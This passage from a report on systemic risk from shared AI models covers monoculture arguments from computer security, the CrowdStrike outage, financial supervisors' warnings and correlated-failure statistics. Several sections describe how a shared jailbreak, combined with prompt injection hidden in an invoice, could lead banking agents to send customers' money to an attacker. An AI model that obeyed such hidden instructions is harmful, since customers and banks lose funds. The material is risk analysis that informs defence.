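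Systemic risk, in the sense used so far, covers both failures that combine and failures that spread. Failures combine in a common shock, when one cause hits many products separately, as when the same jailbreak works in 1,000 shops. They spread through contagion, when damage to one product causes damage to another.

If cutting every connection between the products would leave the losses unchanged, they came from a common shock. If only the products that the attacker reached directly would still fail, the rest of the losses came from contagion.

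In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, including some that banks used for payments. The first failures were a common shock, because each computer failed from the update it had received. A business that couldn't pay its suppliers because its bank was down suffered from contagion. A single event can involve both, and a shared model makes this more likely, because a prompt that gets one agent to pass it on will probably work on the next agent too.

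The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes the use of common AI models with shared cyber weaknesses across the most important financial firms as a "system-wide vulnerability". An attack could then spread through the firms' operational links or a general loss of confidence. The Bank is concerned with whether the damage reaches important markets or vital services such as payments.

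The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk differently. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer through deployers to users. The Act gives developers of models with high-impact capabilities extra duties.

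This kind of spread runs from a model to the products built on it. The Act doesn't require one product to harm another, so a single shock to many products can qualify. It also doesn't require many products to fail. If one jailbroken product could help someone start an epidemic, the model could pose a systemic risk under the Act before any bank or market had a problem.

An event may also be systemic under the financial definition but not under the Act. Suppose hundreds of banks still use an old, unremarkable model to approve payments, and one attack disables them all. Financial supervisors would consider this a systemic event, but it might not count as one under the Act because the danger comes from the banks' dependence on the model, not from any exceptional capability.

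### What financial supervisors have warned about

Financial supervisors have written more about shared AI models than most other regulators have, but that work is rarely about jailbreaks. The Financial Stability Board lists jailbreaking as one way to attack an AI system. It lists reliance on common models as a separate risk, because firms whose models reach the same conclusions may sell the same assets at once and deepen a crisis.

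That behaviour, known as herding, requires no attacker. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, raised the same concern in its June 2026 annual report, asking for supervisors to have a clearer view of model-driven correlated exposures, herding and possible collusion between algorithms, according to elmerdata. The Bank of England returned to the subject in November, examining how AI agents at different institutions might react to similar information, as reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

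Herding and shared jailbreaks both stem from a lack of variety among models, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the other, because two trading models can make opposite trades and still be jailbroken by the same prompt.

Supervisors have also become more worried. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently used it little for critical functions. In April 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability told a parliamentary committee that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks could be expected to grow, perhaps rapidly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

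In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reported that risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses had increased significantly because the newest models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In August, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, Andrew Bailey, urged governments to support the safe release of such models as a priority and called for resilience among the technology providers that many firms share (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that AI agents and open-weight models were deepening the connections between firms through common technologies and providers.

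Most of this growing concern is about criminals using AI to attack banks, rather than attacks on the banks' own assistants. Jailbreaks matter too, because they may give criminals access to the models' hacking skills, which developers try to restrict. An attacker needs only one jailbroken product to get that help, and can use it against a bank that doesn't use the model at all.

None of these documents estimates how much damage a shared jailbreak could do, and supervisors lack much of the information they would need to make such an estimate. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many authorities asked firms about their use of outside AI suppliers, but only a few asked how critical the AI services were. The board found little sign that authorities were examining in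 depth whether firms could switch services.

Dependence on outside suppliers is growing. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, a third of AI uses in UK finance came from third parties, up from 17% two years earlier. Cambridge Judge Business School found in 2026 that 15% of financial firms used DeepSeek's models, but its survey didn't establish whether any of those models could access customers' money.

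### A thousand recipe assistants and a thousand banking agents

Suppose the same jailbreak works in 1,000 recipe assistants, none of which has access to payments, private records or other agents. Anyone who knows the jailbreak can get dangerous information from any of them.

A universal jailbreak of recipe assistants is a common shock without contagion. The deployers suffer some embarrassment and may have to switch their assistants off for a while, but attackers can't use the assistants to empty anyone's accounts. The harm is slight if the jailbroken model gives poor help with weapons. Expert help with a biological weapon would be a grave danger, but a single vulnerable assistant would create most of it. The Act could count that danger as a systemic risk, though a financial supervisor would probably have no reason to act on the recipe assistants themselves.

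Suppose the jailbreak works in 1,000 banking agents that can make payments. Customers who misuse their own agents can mostly spend only their own money. To steal from others, an attacker would combine the jailbreak with a prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in an invoice that a customer's agent will read. If each agent sends £100 from each of 200 customers' accounts before the bank stops it, the attacker steals £20 million. A large banking system could absorb that loss. It is still a common shock, because cutting the connections between the banks would not change the total.

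Contagion could begin in two ways. The hostile text might travel with a payment or message to another bank's agent, although the experiments with email assistants are only indirect evidence that this would work. Or, without any further hacking, banks that can't tell good instructions from bad might stop all payments from their agents while they investigate, which could eventually harm even banks that have never used AI. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has described how an outage can turn into a shortage of cash. Firms don't receive money they were counting on, fail to meet demands for collateral (assets they must hand over as security), and lose the confidence of customers, who withdraw their funds.

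How likely this is depends heavily on which banks are involved. A thousand agents at small lenders might cause less disruption than five at banks that process payments for other banks. The agents' permissions also matter. If they could read balances but not move money, the attacker could steal private information, and those losses would add up across customers, but the banks would have much less reason to halt payments.

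## The monoculture argument in computer security, and the replies to it

Farmers who plant a monoculture, a single variety of a crop, can lose all of it to one disease. In the early 2000s, security experts began to call the dominance of Microsoft Windows a monoculture too. Schneider and Lala (2009) use the word for a population of computers in which a large fraction run the same software. The experts disagreed about how dangerous this was, and many of their arguments also apply to foundation models.

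### The case against Windows

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk in its own right. Their argument has five steps:

1. Nearly all computers run the same operating system. One estimate they cited put Windows at 94% of US consumer sales in 2002, and another put its market share above 97%.
2. Copies of the same software have the same flaws.
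3. An attack on one of those flaws therefore works on nearly all computers.
4. Networks connect the computers, so each infected machine can attack others, and the damage cascades.
5. A product that dominates its market therefore adds to the danger simply by being dominant.

A spare computer protects against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that exploits a flaw it shares with the original.

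The seven experts also criticized the quality of Microsoft's software. They estimated that Windows had four to six times as much code as its competitors, assumed that flaws grow with the square of the amount of code, and concluded that Windows should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This was a rough guess about Microsoft's engineering, and the monoculture argument doesn't depend on it.

They wanted governments to require that no operating system run on more than half the machines in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details that rivals needed to make compatible products, so that customers could switch.

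RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) pointed out that the publisher was a trade group closely associated with Microsoft's main competitors. The group said the experts had reached their conclusions independently. Daniel Geer, the lead author, said he lost his job because of the paper. His employer was @Stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft. Both companies denied that Microsoft had played a part in his departure, according to eWeek.

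### The worm outbreaks

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network, often without anyone opening a file. Geer and colleagues relied mainly on the worms Nimda, Slammer and SoBig. Nimda could get into a computer through any of five flaws. They quoted a security firm's estimate that SoBig alone did nearly $30 billion of damage, but that figure is hard to check.

Researchers counted the victims of some outbreaks more carefully. The figures below for the Code Red worm come from *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy. Those for Slammer come from *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), and those for Blaster from *Risks of Monoculture*, a column by the computer scientist Mark Stamp. CAIDA, a research centre that measures the internet, counted the victims of Witty.

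| Worm | Date | Computers infected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | July 2001 | more than 359,000 | under 14 hours |
| Slammer | January 2003 | at least 75,000 | 10 minutes for over 90% of vulnerable machines |
| Blaster | August 2003 | more than 1.4 million | under a month |
| Witty | March 2004 | about 12,000 | about 30 minutes longer than Slammer |

Geer and colleagues wrote that Nimda and Slammer had attacked millions of Windows computers, but Slammer probably accounted for few of them, because it exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, which most Windows users didn't have. Slammer still disrupted flights and cash machines, mostly by flooding networks with traffic.

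Slammer's speed shows what a limit on market share could and couldn't have done. The worm tried internet addresses at random. If each infected machine tries *s* addresses a second, *N* machines are vulnerable and there are *A* addresses in all, then early in the outbreak each infected machine finds new victims at the rate

*r* = *sN* / *A*

Moore and colleagues estimated that an infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average in the early phase. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, each infected machine would find a new victim every 14 seconds. Each victim then starts searching, so infections grow exponentially until few vulnerable machines are left.

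If half of those machines had run a rival's database without the flaw, each infected machine would have found a victim every 29 seconds, and the outbreak would have reached half as many computers in roughly twice the time. Halving the damage is valuable, but 20 minutes is still too short for people to respond. In the real outbreak, filtering began long after Slammer had infected almost every machine it could.

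### Are the machines really alike?

Bruce Schneier helped write the 2003 report and later criticised it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) points out that two computers with the same operating system may have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion it might have reached. This is good evidence that an attack on a dominant product need not hit most of its users, although ten million infected computers are still a serious problem.

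A software maker can also make the copies differ on purpose. Many attacks of the time exploited a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker take control of a program by writing data beyond the space set aside for it. These attacks tend to depend on the program's exact memory layout, so if each copy has a different layout, the attack will usually crash the program instead of taking it over. Stamp describes a more thorough version, in which every copy does the same job with substantially different code.

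*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) came out of a workshop on the US Air Force's plan to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The report recommended that the Air Force move to Windows Vista because Microsoft had built memory shuffling into it. It also warned that shuffling works only some of the time and turns break-ins into outages, which is a poor trade for a system that has to stay running.

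Conversely, products from different companies may be more alike than they look, because all computers on the internet have to follow some common standards. Stamp gives the example of an attack that floods a machine with requests to open a connection. The attack abuses the rules for opening connections, so switching to another brand of software that follows the same rules doesn't help.

In *Monoculture*, a mailing-list message, Sommerfeld (2003) replied that most exploitable flaws come from mistakes in implementing a standard, not from the standard itself. Two companies that write their own code for the same standard will often make different mistakes. But companies also reuse each other's code. By 2014, Geer was more worried about widely reused components than about Windows, according to Slashdot. One such component was OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained the Heartbleed flaw.

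### Does diversity stop an attacker?

Schneier also argues that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so adding a second operating system gives attackers another way in. Schneider explains that machines inside an organisation tend to trust each other more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who breaks into any one can use that trust to reach the rest.

Suppose an operating system has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. A company that uses only that system has a 10% chance that all its machines are exposed. If it moves half its machines to a second system with the same chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that some machines are exposed rises to 19%, while the chance that all of them are falls to 1%. The company is still worse off if an attacker who controls either half can get into the other, for example by using passwords stored on the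 exposed machines.

Whether a diversity of AI models reduces the damage from jailbreaks depends on the harm. Diversity helps an attacker who wants dangerous information, because only one of the models has to provide it. But it can limit thefts from separate shops, because a jailbreak that works on one shop's model may fail on another's.

Even where diversity helps, the market may not supply enough of it. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one flaw, but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three such systems for personal computers. Schneier writes that in monoculture terms "two is little better than one". That seems too pessimistic, since a hospital that keeps half its computers running can still treat some patients.

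Choosing an unpopular product gives little protection. The Witty worm infected a population of only about 12,000 machines. Moore and colleagues had predicted the year before that small populations could be attacked this way, reasoning that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour.

### Are identical systems easier to defend?

The Air Force workshop concluded that the plan for identical desktops should go ahead. Its participants believed that most attacks exploited careless settings, and experts can check one standard configuration far more thoroughly than thousands of different ones. Schneider acknowledges that they had no data on how common such attacks were. They also expected attackers to turn to flaws in the software itself once the settings were secure, so they wanted memory shuffling as well. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and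 Schneider, 2009), written by two of the workshop's organisers, defends this combination and says that the usual view of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads".

Identical machines can also help protect each other. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis (2005), in *Application Communities*, proposed dividing the work of detecting attacks among many copies of the same program, where each copy sends alerts to the others. They estimated that 15,000 copies of Apache, a program that runs websites, could monitor for new faults with each running 6% slower.

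A warning or a fix helps only if it arrives before the attack. Microsoft released a fix about six months before Slammer exploited the flaw, but many people hadn't installed it. Netcraft's *CAIDA Witty Exposes Spectacular Failure of Patch System* reports that the Witty worm struck the day after the flaw it exploited became public, and got in through the victims' own firewall software. These outbreaks suggest that uniformity makes fixes cheaper to produce, but doesn't ensure that users get them in time.

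### Is dominance worth breaking up?

In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied to Geer that diversity has a cost. An airline standardises its aircraft because that makes them cheaper to buy, run and maintain, even though flying more types would reduce the chance that a design defect grounds its fleet. Companies that write their own applications would also have to rewrite them for each operating system.

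Geer thought the savings from uniformity were partly an illusion. A farming monoculture needs more and more fertiliser and pesticide, and he saw the growing labour of system administrators as the equivalent in computing. Stamp adds that each buyer of the popular product gets the savings, while everyone on the internet bears the added risk. If so, the savings explain why buyers choose the popular product, but don't show that society is better off.

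A dominant company can also improve its security. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) observes that much of the original argument concerned Microsoft's culture of insecurity, and that few people had expected the company to take security seriously. Schneier concluded that diversity was important, but that investing in protecting existing systems was even more important.

### CrowdStrike

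On 19 July 2024, an update to Falcon, CrowdStrike's program for protecting computers from malicious software, crashed computers running it. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. It nevertheless halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, according to TechTarget. Microsoft attributed the wide effects to CrowdStrike's popularity with organisations that run critical services.

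The outage strongly supports the claim that machines sharing the same software fail together. The local differences that had limited the Storm worm helped little, because the update arrived through a channel that every customer trusted. The failure also did not need to spread from one machine to another, so a disaster can happen without the fourth step of the 2003 argument.

The CrowdStrike outage also exposes a weakness in the proposed 50% limit on operating systems. The limit would have left some organisations with more working computers, but it wouldn't have identified CrowdStrike as a danger. A regulator looking at Windows machines worldwide would have found CrowdStrike's software on fewer than one in a hundred. To find the risk, the regulator would have had to ask which security software airlines and hospitals used, and what would stop working if it failed.

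The argument that identical systems are easier to update looks weaker after the CrowdStrike outage, which was caused by the ability to update millions of machines at once. Repair took longer than the failure, and Microsoft published instructions for fixing machines by hand while it worked with CrowdStrike on a faster method for its cloud customers. Architecture and Governance's *Software Monocultures* still defended uniformity, calling such outages irritating but not unusual and arguing that malicious behaviour is much easier to spot when all the systems are alike.

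But CrowdStrike was an accident, and diversity works better against accidents than against attacks. Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, explains that running different systems helps against random, independent faults, but an intelligent attacker can defeat two systems with about twice the effort of defeating one. A hospital that had split its computers evenly between two security products would probably have kept half of them running in July 2024, but it could lose more to someone who had prepared an attack on each product.

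### When everyone uses the same algorithm

In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan extended the idea from software flaws to bad decisions. They showed that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them used before. This can happen without an attack or any other unexpected shock.

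Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that two firms each want to hire one person and only one applicant is outstanding. Each firm's own staff identify her 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A commercial screening tool identifies her 80% of the time. If both firms rely on their staff, both overlook her only 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). If both use the tool, both overlook her 20% of the time, because they share its mistakes. Assuming each firm is equally likely to get her when both want her, each firm's chance of hiring her falls from about 47% to 40%. Both firms and the applicant are therefore worse off with the tool, even though it is better at identifying her than either firm's staff.

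Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems that share components really do fail the same people. They call it a systemic failure when a person gets a bad outcome from every decision-maker, and compare how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance:

*H* = (share of people whom all the systems fail) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

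If three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, all three would wrongly reject the same 0.8% by chance. If all three actually wrongly reject the same 4%, *H* is 5, the actual rate divided by the chance rate. An *H* of 1 means the systems fail the same people no more often than chance predicts.

Systems that shared training data had reliably higher values of *H* across three datasets. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers. In both the image and the language experiments, training a small add-on to an unchanged model produced more shared failures than fine-tuning the model did.

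This finding is more worrying for today's products than "mixed effects" may suggest, because most deployers adapt a model by writing instructions for it, which also leaves its parameters unchanged. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test that method, and they used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are much smaller and older than the models companies rent now. They also measured ordinary mistakes rather than failures that someone caused on purpose. Their results therefore support the idea that light customisation leaves products alike, but can't be used to estimate how many of those products one jailbreak would defeat.

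### Which steps hold for foundation models

The claim that most machines run the same software is partly true of AI products. Anthropic's estimated 55% share of enterprise spending is slightly above the limit that Geer and colleagues wanted for operating systems, but that share covers several models. *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, also notes that there is no agreed point at which a market becomes a monoculture. The CrowdStrike outage suggests that overall share may be the wrong measure. It would be more useful to know whether the banks that process other banks' payments all use the same model.

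The claim that copies share flaws is truer of foundation models than it was of Windows. Two products that call the same version of GPT use the same parameters, so they don't differ the way an updated computer differs from a neglected one. A deployer's filters and limits on tools correspond to the firewalls in Schneier's reply. They can help a great deal, but they didn't fully protect any of the chatbots and text generators that Palo Alto Networks tested.

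A single attack may often reach most products built on the same version of a model, but the 2026 jailbreak tests suggest that it doesn't reach most products on the market.

Of the monoculture argument's claims, the one about spreading fits foundation models least well. An ordinary jailbreak doesn't copy itself, so an attacker has to enter it into each product or publish it for others to use. Self-copying prompt injections do spread, but so far only in experiments. Even without spreading, shared models could cause many systems to fail at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did.

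The remaining claim is that dominance is dangerous in itself. Stamp notes that attackers have more reason to attack a monoculture because the results are more spectacular. A jailbreak of a popular model is likewise worth more effort than one of an obscure model. But a developer with many customers can also afford better protection. Few small developers could match OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. Moving some of OpenAI's customers to less popular models would reduce the number of products that one jailbreak could reach, but might leave those customers easier to attack.

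### Central hosting and monitoring

In 2003 each owner of a vulnerable computer had to install Microsoft's fix, and delays in doing so left machines open to the Slammer worm. A developer that hosts its own AI model can avoid much of this delay by adding a safeguard itself, which protects the products that use the model without their deployers doing anything. This doesn't help with open-weight models, where whoever runs a copy has to install the fix, much as Windows owners did in 2003.

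Central hosting also creates the risk of an accidental outage like the one CrowdStrike caused. If a developer changed a classifier and it began to block ordinary requests by mistake, thousands of products could stop working at once.

A developer that hosts its model can also monitor many products together, because it already receives the requests from all of them. In the proposal by Locasto and colleagues, the copies of Apache would have had to coordinate to do this. If the developer notices a new jailbreak in a tutoring app, it may be able to block the same wording in a bank's assistant an hour later. It may see less when a deployer rents the model through another company's cloud. Monitoring is better at limiting repeated thefts than at keeping dangerous information secret.

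### Weaknesses that nobody wrote

A buffer overflow is a mistake in particular lines of code, so a programmer can correct those lines and check that the attack no longer works. A model's weakness to a jailbreak comes from its training and depends on a very large number of parameters, so there is usually no single faulty part to replace. Further training or a classifier may block one wording of a jailbreak while similar ones still work. AISI expected this after OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6 Sol.

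Learned weaknesses also make it harder to gain protection by switching suppliers. Linux didn't have the flaw that Slammer exploited because it didn't include Microsoft's database code. Claude and GPT also come from different developers, but their training data overlap. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that models from different companies can therefore have similar weaknesses, and cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem also proposes a broader hypothesis, that AI systems which write, defend and test software will tend to fail together. Nobody has yet measured this across all three jobs.

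Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain when training more models helps. If a model's mistake comes from the random choices made during training, another model trained on the same data may avoid it. If the data contain nothing that would teach the right answer, every model trained on them may make the same mistake. When a certain type of case makes up a fraction *p* of all cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen examples include none of that type is

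(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a type that makes up one case in 1,000, the chance is about 37% with 1,000 examples and less than 1% with 5,000.

Cohen and colleagues wrote about people wrongly refused loans or jobs, but their reasoning also applies to safety training. If several developers share training examples that lack a particular disguise for harmful requests, all their models may comply with requests that use it. The figure of less than 1% applies less well, because attackers don't choose disguises at random but keep trying until they find one that the examples left out. A deployer that uses two suppliers may therefore have less protection than it would expect from that figure, and how much less depends on how often the two models fail together.

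## Models of correlated failure, with a worked example

Suppose each of 1,000 downstream products has a 5% chance of breaking in a given year. A product breaks if attackers find a jailbreak that works on it and use it to do harm. The 5% is invented, since nobody has measured the real figure.

The expected number of broken products is 50 whether all 1,000 run on the same model or each runs on a different one, because averages add up the same way whether or not failures are correlated. Correlation affects how far the number in a single year can stray from that average.

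### How far a year can stray from the average

Statisticians measure the link between two products' failures with a correlation, written *ρ*. It is 0 if the products break independently and 1 if they always break together. At a correlation of 0.2, learning that one product has broken raises the chance that another breaks in the same year from 5% to 24%.

If *n* products each break with probability *p*, and every pair has the correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number of broken products is

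*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

The standard deviation, a rough measure of how far a year usually lands from the average, is the square root of the variance.

The formula comes from scoring each product 1 if it breaks and 0 if it doesn't, then finding the variance of the total. Each product's score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0475 here. If the products are independent, these variances add up to *np*(1 − *p*), or 47.5. If they tend to break together, each product adds another *ρp*(1 − *p*) for each of the other *n* − 1 products, which comes to *n*(*n* − 1)*ρp*(1 − *p*) across all *n* products. Adding the two sums gives the formula.

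| Correlation between products | Expected number broken | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 98 |
| 1 (all share one fate) | 50 | 218 |

If the products fail independently, between 30 and 70 of them fail in almost every year. If they always fail together, then on average none fail in 19 years out of 20, and all 1,000 fail in the remaining year.

Even a weak correlation between products matters when there are many of them, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of products. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 7 to 23.

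Deployers' own protections make failures less correlated across products built on the same model. Suppose the model breaks in 10% of years, and each deployer's filters and limits then protect its product half the time, independently of the others. Each product's risk is still 5%, but the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.47, and the standard deviation of the number of products that fail in a year falls from 218 to 150. About 500 products fail in a bad year instead of 1,000, but bad years are twice as frequent.

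### The same correlation can hide very different disasters

The average and the correlation don't determine how likely the worst case is. In each row of the following table, the expected number of broken products is 50 and the standard deviation is about 98.

| How the products are linked | An ordinary year | Chance that all 1,000 break |
|---|---|---|
| A rare event breaks everything, and each product also has a separate 4% risk | about 40 broken | about 1 in 100 |
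| Five equally used models break independently, and each takes all its products with it | none broken | about 1 in 3 million |
| The level of danger varies smoothly from year to year, and products break independently at that year's level | often fewer than ten broken | about 1 in 200 billion |

The last row uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard choice in studies of correlated computer failures. A regulator who knew only the average and the correlation couldn't tell which row described the market.

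Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that the same problem arises with any group of three or more models. How often they are all wrong together can't be calculated from each model's error rate and the correlation between each pair's errors. Chen then tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to every pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%. Chen's explanation is that some problems make every model fail, as in the first row of the table, and that pairwise statistics can't represent this.

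The share of questions that all the models get wrong also limits what a deployer can gain by combining them. Software that picks one model's answer to each question, or lets the models vote, can't be right when every model is wrong.

### One model or ten

Now suppose that each model has a 5% chance of breaking, and that when a model breaks, every product built on it breaks too. The 1,000 products could all use one model or be split equally among ten.

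If the ten models break independently, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, and the chance that all ten break is 0.05<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>−13</sup>.

Assuming independence is optimistic for AI models that learned from much of the same text. A common-cause model, which engineers use to study the reliability of backup systems, relaxes this assumption. It divides each AI model's risk into a part that affects all the models at once and a part that affects each one separately. Suppose 30% of each model's 5% annual risk is common. Then there is a 1.5% chance each year of a jailbreak that works on all ten models. Each model also has a separate risk of about 3.6%, which keeps its total at 5%.

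| | One model | Ten independent models | Ten models, 30% of risk in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of products broken | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 218 | 69 | 131 |
| Chance that some model breaks | 5% | 40% | 31% |
| Chance that at least half the products break | 5% | 0.006% | 1.5% |
| Chance that every product breaks | 5% | about 10<sup>−13</sup> | 1.5% |

Even with the common cause, using ten models makes the worst year, in which every product breaks, about a third as likely. But adding more models soon stops helping. With 100 models and the same common cause, the chance that every product breaks would still be 1.5%, while the chance that some model breaks would rise to 97%. Once there are a few models, reducing the common part of the risk lowers the chance of the worst case more than adding a model from another supplier does.

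The 5% looks too low, given that testers at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model they tried by the end of 2025. A skilled attacker's chance of jailbreaking a given model at some point in the year may be close to 100%. The arithmetic still works if the 5% is instead the share of the year during which each model has a working jailbreak that its developer hasn't yet fixed, which is about 18 days. With ten independent models, at least one is vulnerable on about 146 days a year, but all ten are almost never vulnerable on the same day.

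### When concentration raises the expected loss

If every broken product costs £10,000, the expected loss is £500,000 a year whether the products use one model, ten, or a thousand. Concentration makes the losses arrive together, but it raises the expected loss only if damage grows faster than the number of failures or if concentration changes the 5% probability.

Damage could grow faster than the number of broken products because victims compete for help. Suppose the first 100 broken products cost £10,000 each, but every further one costs £30,000 because security firms are overbooked. With a single model, there is a 5% chance of losing £28 million, so the expected loss is £1.4 million. With ten independent models it is about £700,000, and with ten models that share 30% of their risk it is about £870,000. Damage probably grows even faster in banking, because the failure of many payment systems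 at once could harm firms that don't use AI at all.

Damage from dangerous information grows more slowly than the number of failures, because an attacker needs only one good answer. If all the models would be equally useful to an attacker, the expected harm depends on the chance that at least one breaks. That chance is 5% with one model and 31% or 40% with ten, so concentration reduces the expected harm.

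Concentration can also raise or lower the 5% yearly risk. A dominant model attracts more attackers, but its developer can afford better defences. In the example with overbooked security firms, a single model would have to cut its yearly risk from 5% to about 2.5% to match the expected loss from ten independent models. If the ten share 30% of their risk, a cut to 3.1% would be enough. The best-funded developers may well have risks that much lower than their smaller rivals. FAR.AI found that some models cost far more to jailbreak than others, although its dollar figures don't translate into yearly risks.

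### What the economics of information security adds

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) uses "systematic" for risks that come from a weakness many firms share, and "systemic" for those that spread by contagion. The 1,000 products face only systematic risk. With contagion, each failure would make others more likely, so the expected number of broken products would rise above 50.

In *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria distinguished correlation inside a firm from correlation across firms. An employee who turns against a firm may damage many of its computers but none at other firms, so correlation is high inside the firm and low across firms. A worm that exploits Windows causes high correlation at both levels.

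The two levels affect different sides of the insurance market. A firm whose systems all fail together can lose everything in one day, so it has more reason to buy insurance. An insurer worries about many customers claiming at once. Suppose it covers all 1,000 products for £10,000 each. It expects to pay £500,000 a year regardless of how the failures are linked. If they are independent, even the worst year in a hundred brings only about 67 claims, or £670,000. If all the products fail together, the insurer must be able to pay £10 million. Keeping that much available is expensive, so premiums rise even though no individual product has become riskier.

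Böhme and Kataria simulated such a market in a second paper, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*. They also made rough estimates of the correlation of risks within firms and across them, using a network of decoy computers that recorded attacks. According to Woods and Simpson's *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts* (2018), Böhme and Kataria concluded that insurance works best for risks with high correlation within firms and low correlation across them. A prompt injection written for one bank's payment tools fits that description, but a jailbreak that works on every product built on GPT can hit many of an insurer's customers in the same week.

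Woods and Simpson add that variety helps defenders learn. They simulated an insurer that sees which defences failed at each of its customers and passes on what it learns. This could raise all the firms' revenues, but only if the customers defended themselves in different ways. If everyone has the same defences, an attack on one customer reveals little that the others wouldn't soon have found out themselves.

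Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, asked when a firm should split its machines between two kinds of software. In their model, attacks on the first kind arrive at rate *a* and attacks on the second at rate *ma*. Some attacks work on both, and these arrive at rate *ca*. The firm that uses both kinds therefore faces attacks at the rate

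(1 + *m* − *c*)*a*

Suppose the two kinds are equally popular with attackers, so *m* is 1, and *c* is 0.3. A firm with half its machines on each faces 1.7 times as many attacks as a firm that uses only one, but 82% of those attacks can reach only half its machines. Both firms have the same expected number of failures, but the mixed firm's losses vary less. Chen and colleagues prove that when attack rates are comparable, anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the mixture.

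The advantage can disappear when the attack rates differ. If attackers target the second kind three times as often, a firm that moves half its machines to it doubles its expected number of failures. Chen and colleagues tie the attack rate to market share, since popular software attracts more attacks. For AI models, the relevant rate would be that of successful attacks, which depends on the developer's safeguards as well as the model's popularity. A deployer that adds a poorly defended second model for diversity may be worse off.

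The same research also models repair as a queue, which explains why damage can grow faster than the number of failures. If a team can repair ten products a day, a product that breaks alone is working again within a few hours. If 1,000 break together, the last one waits 100 days and the average wait is about 50. Fifty separate failures cause about five days of lost service in total, while one failure of all 1,000 causes about 50,000. The queue would be much shorter if the developer could repair all the products with a single fix.

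### Counting the attacks an attacker needs

A correlation describes how often models fail together and treats those failures as random. But attackers choose what to try, and someone who can use two jailbreaks may not need one that works on every model. That attacker cares about how many different jailbreaks it takes to break most of the models.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure of this in October 2026. Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group:

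SAR = (fewest attacks that break the chosen share) / (number of models)

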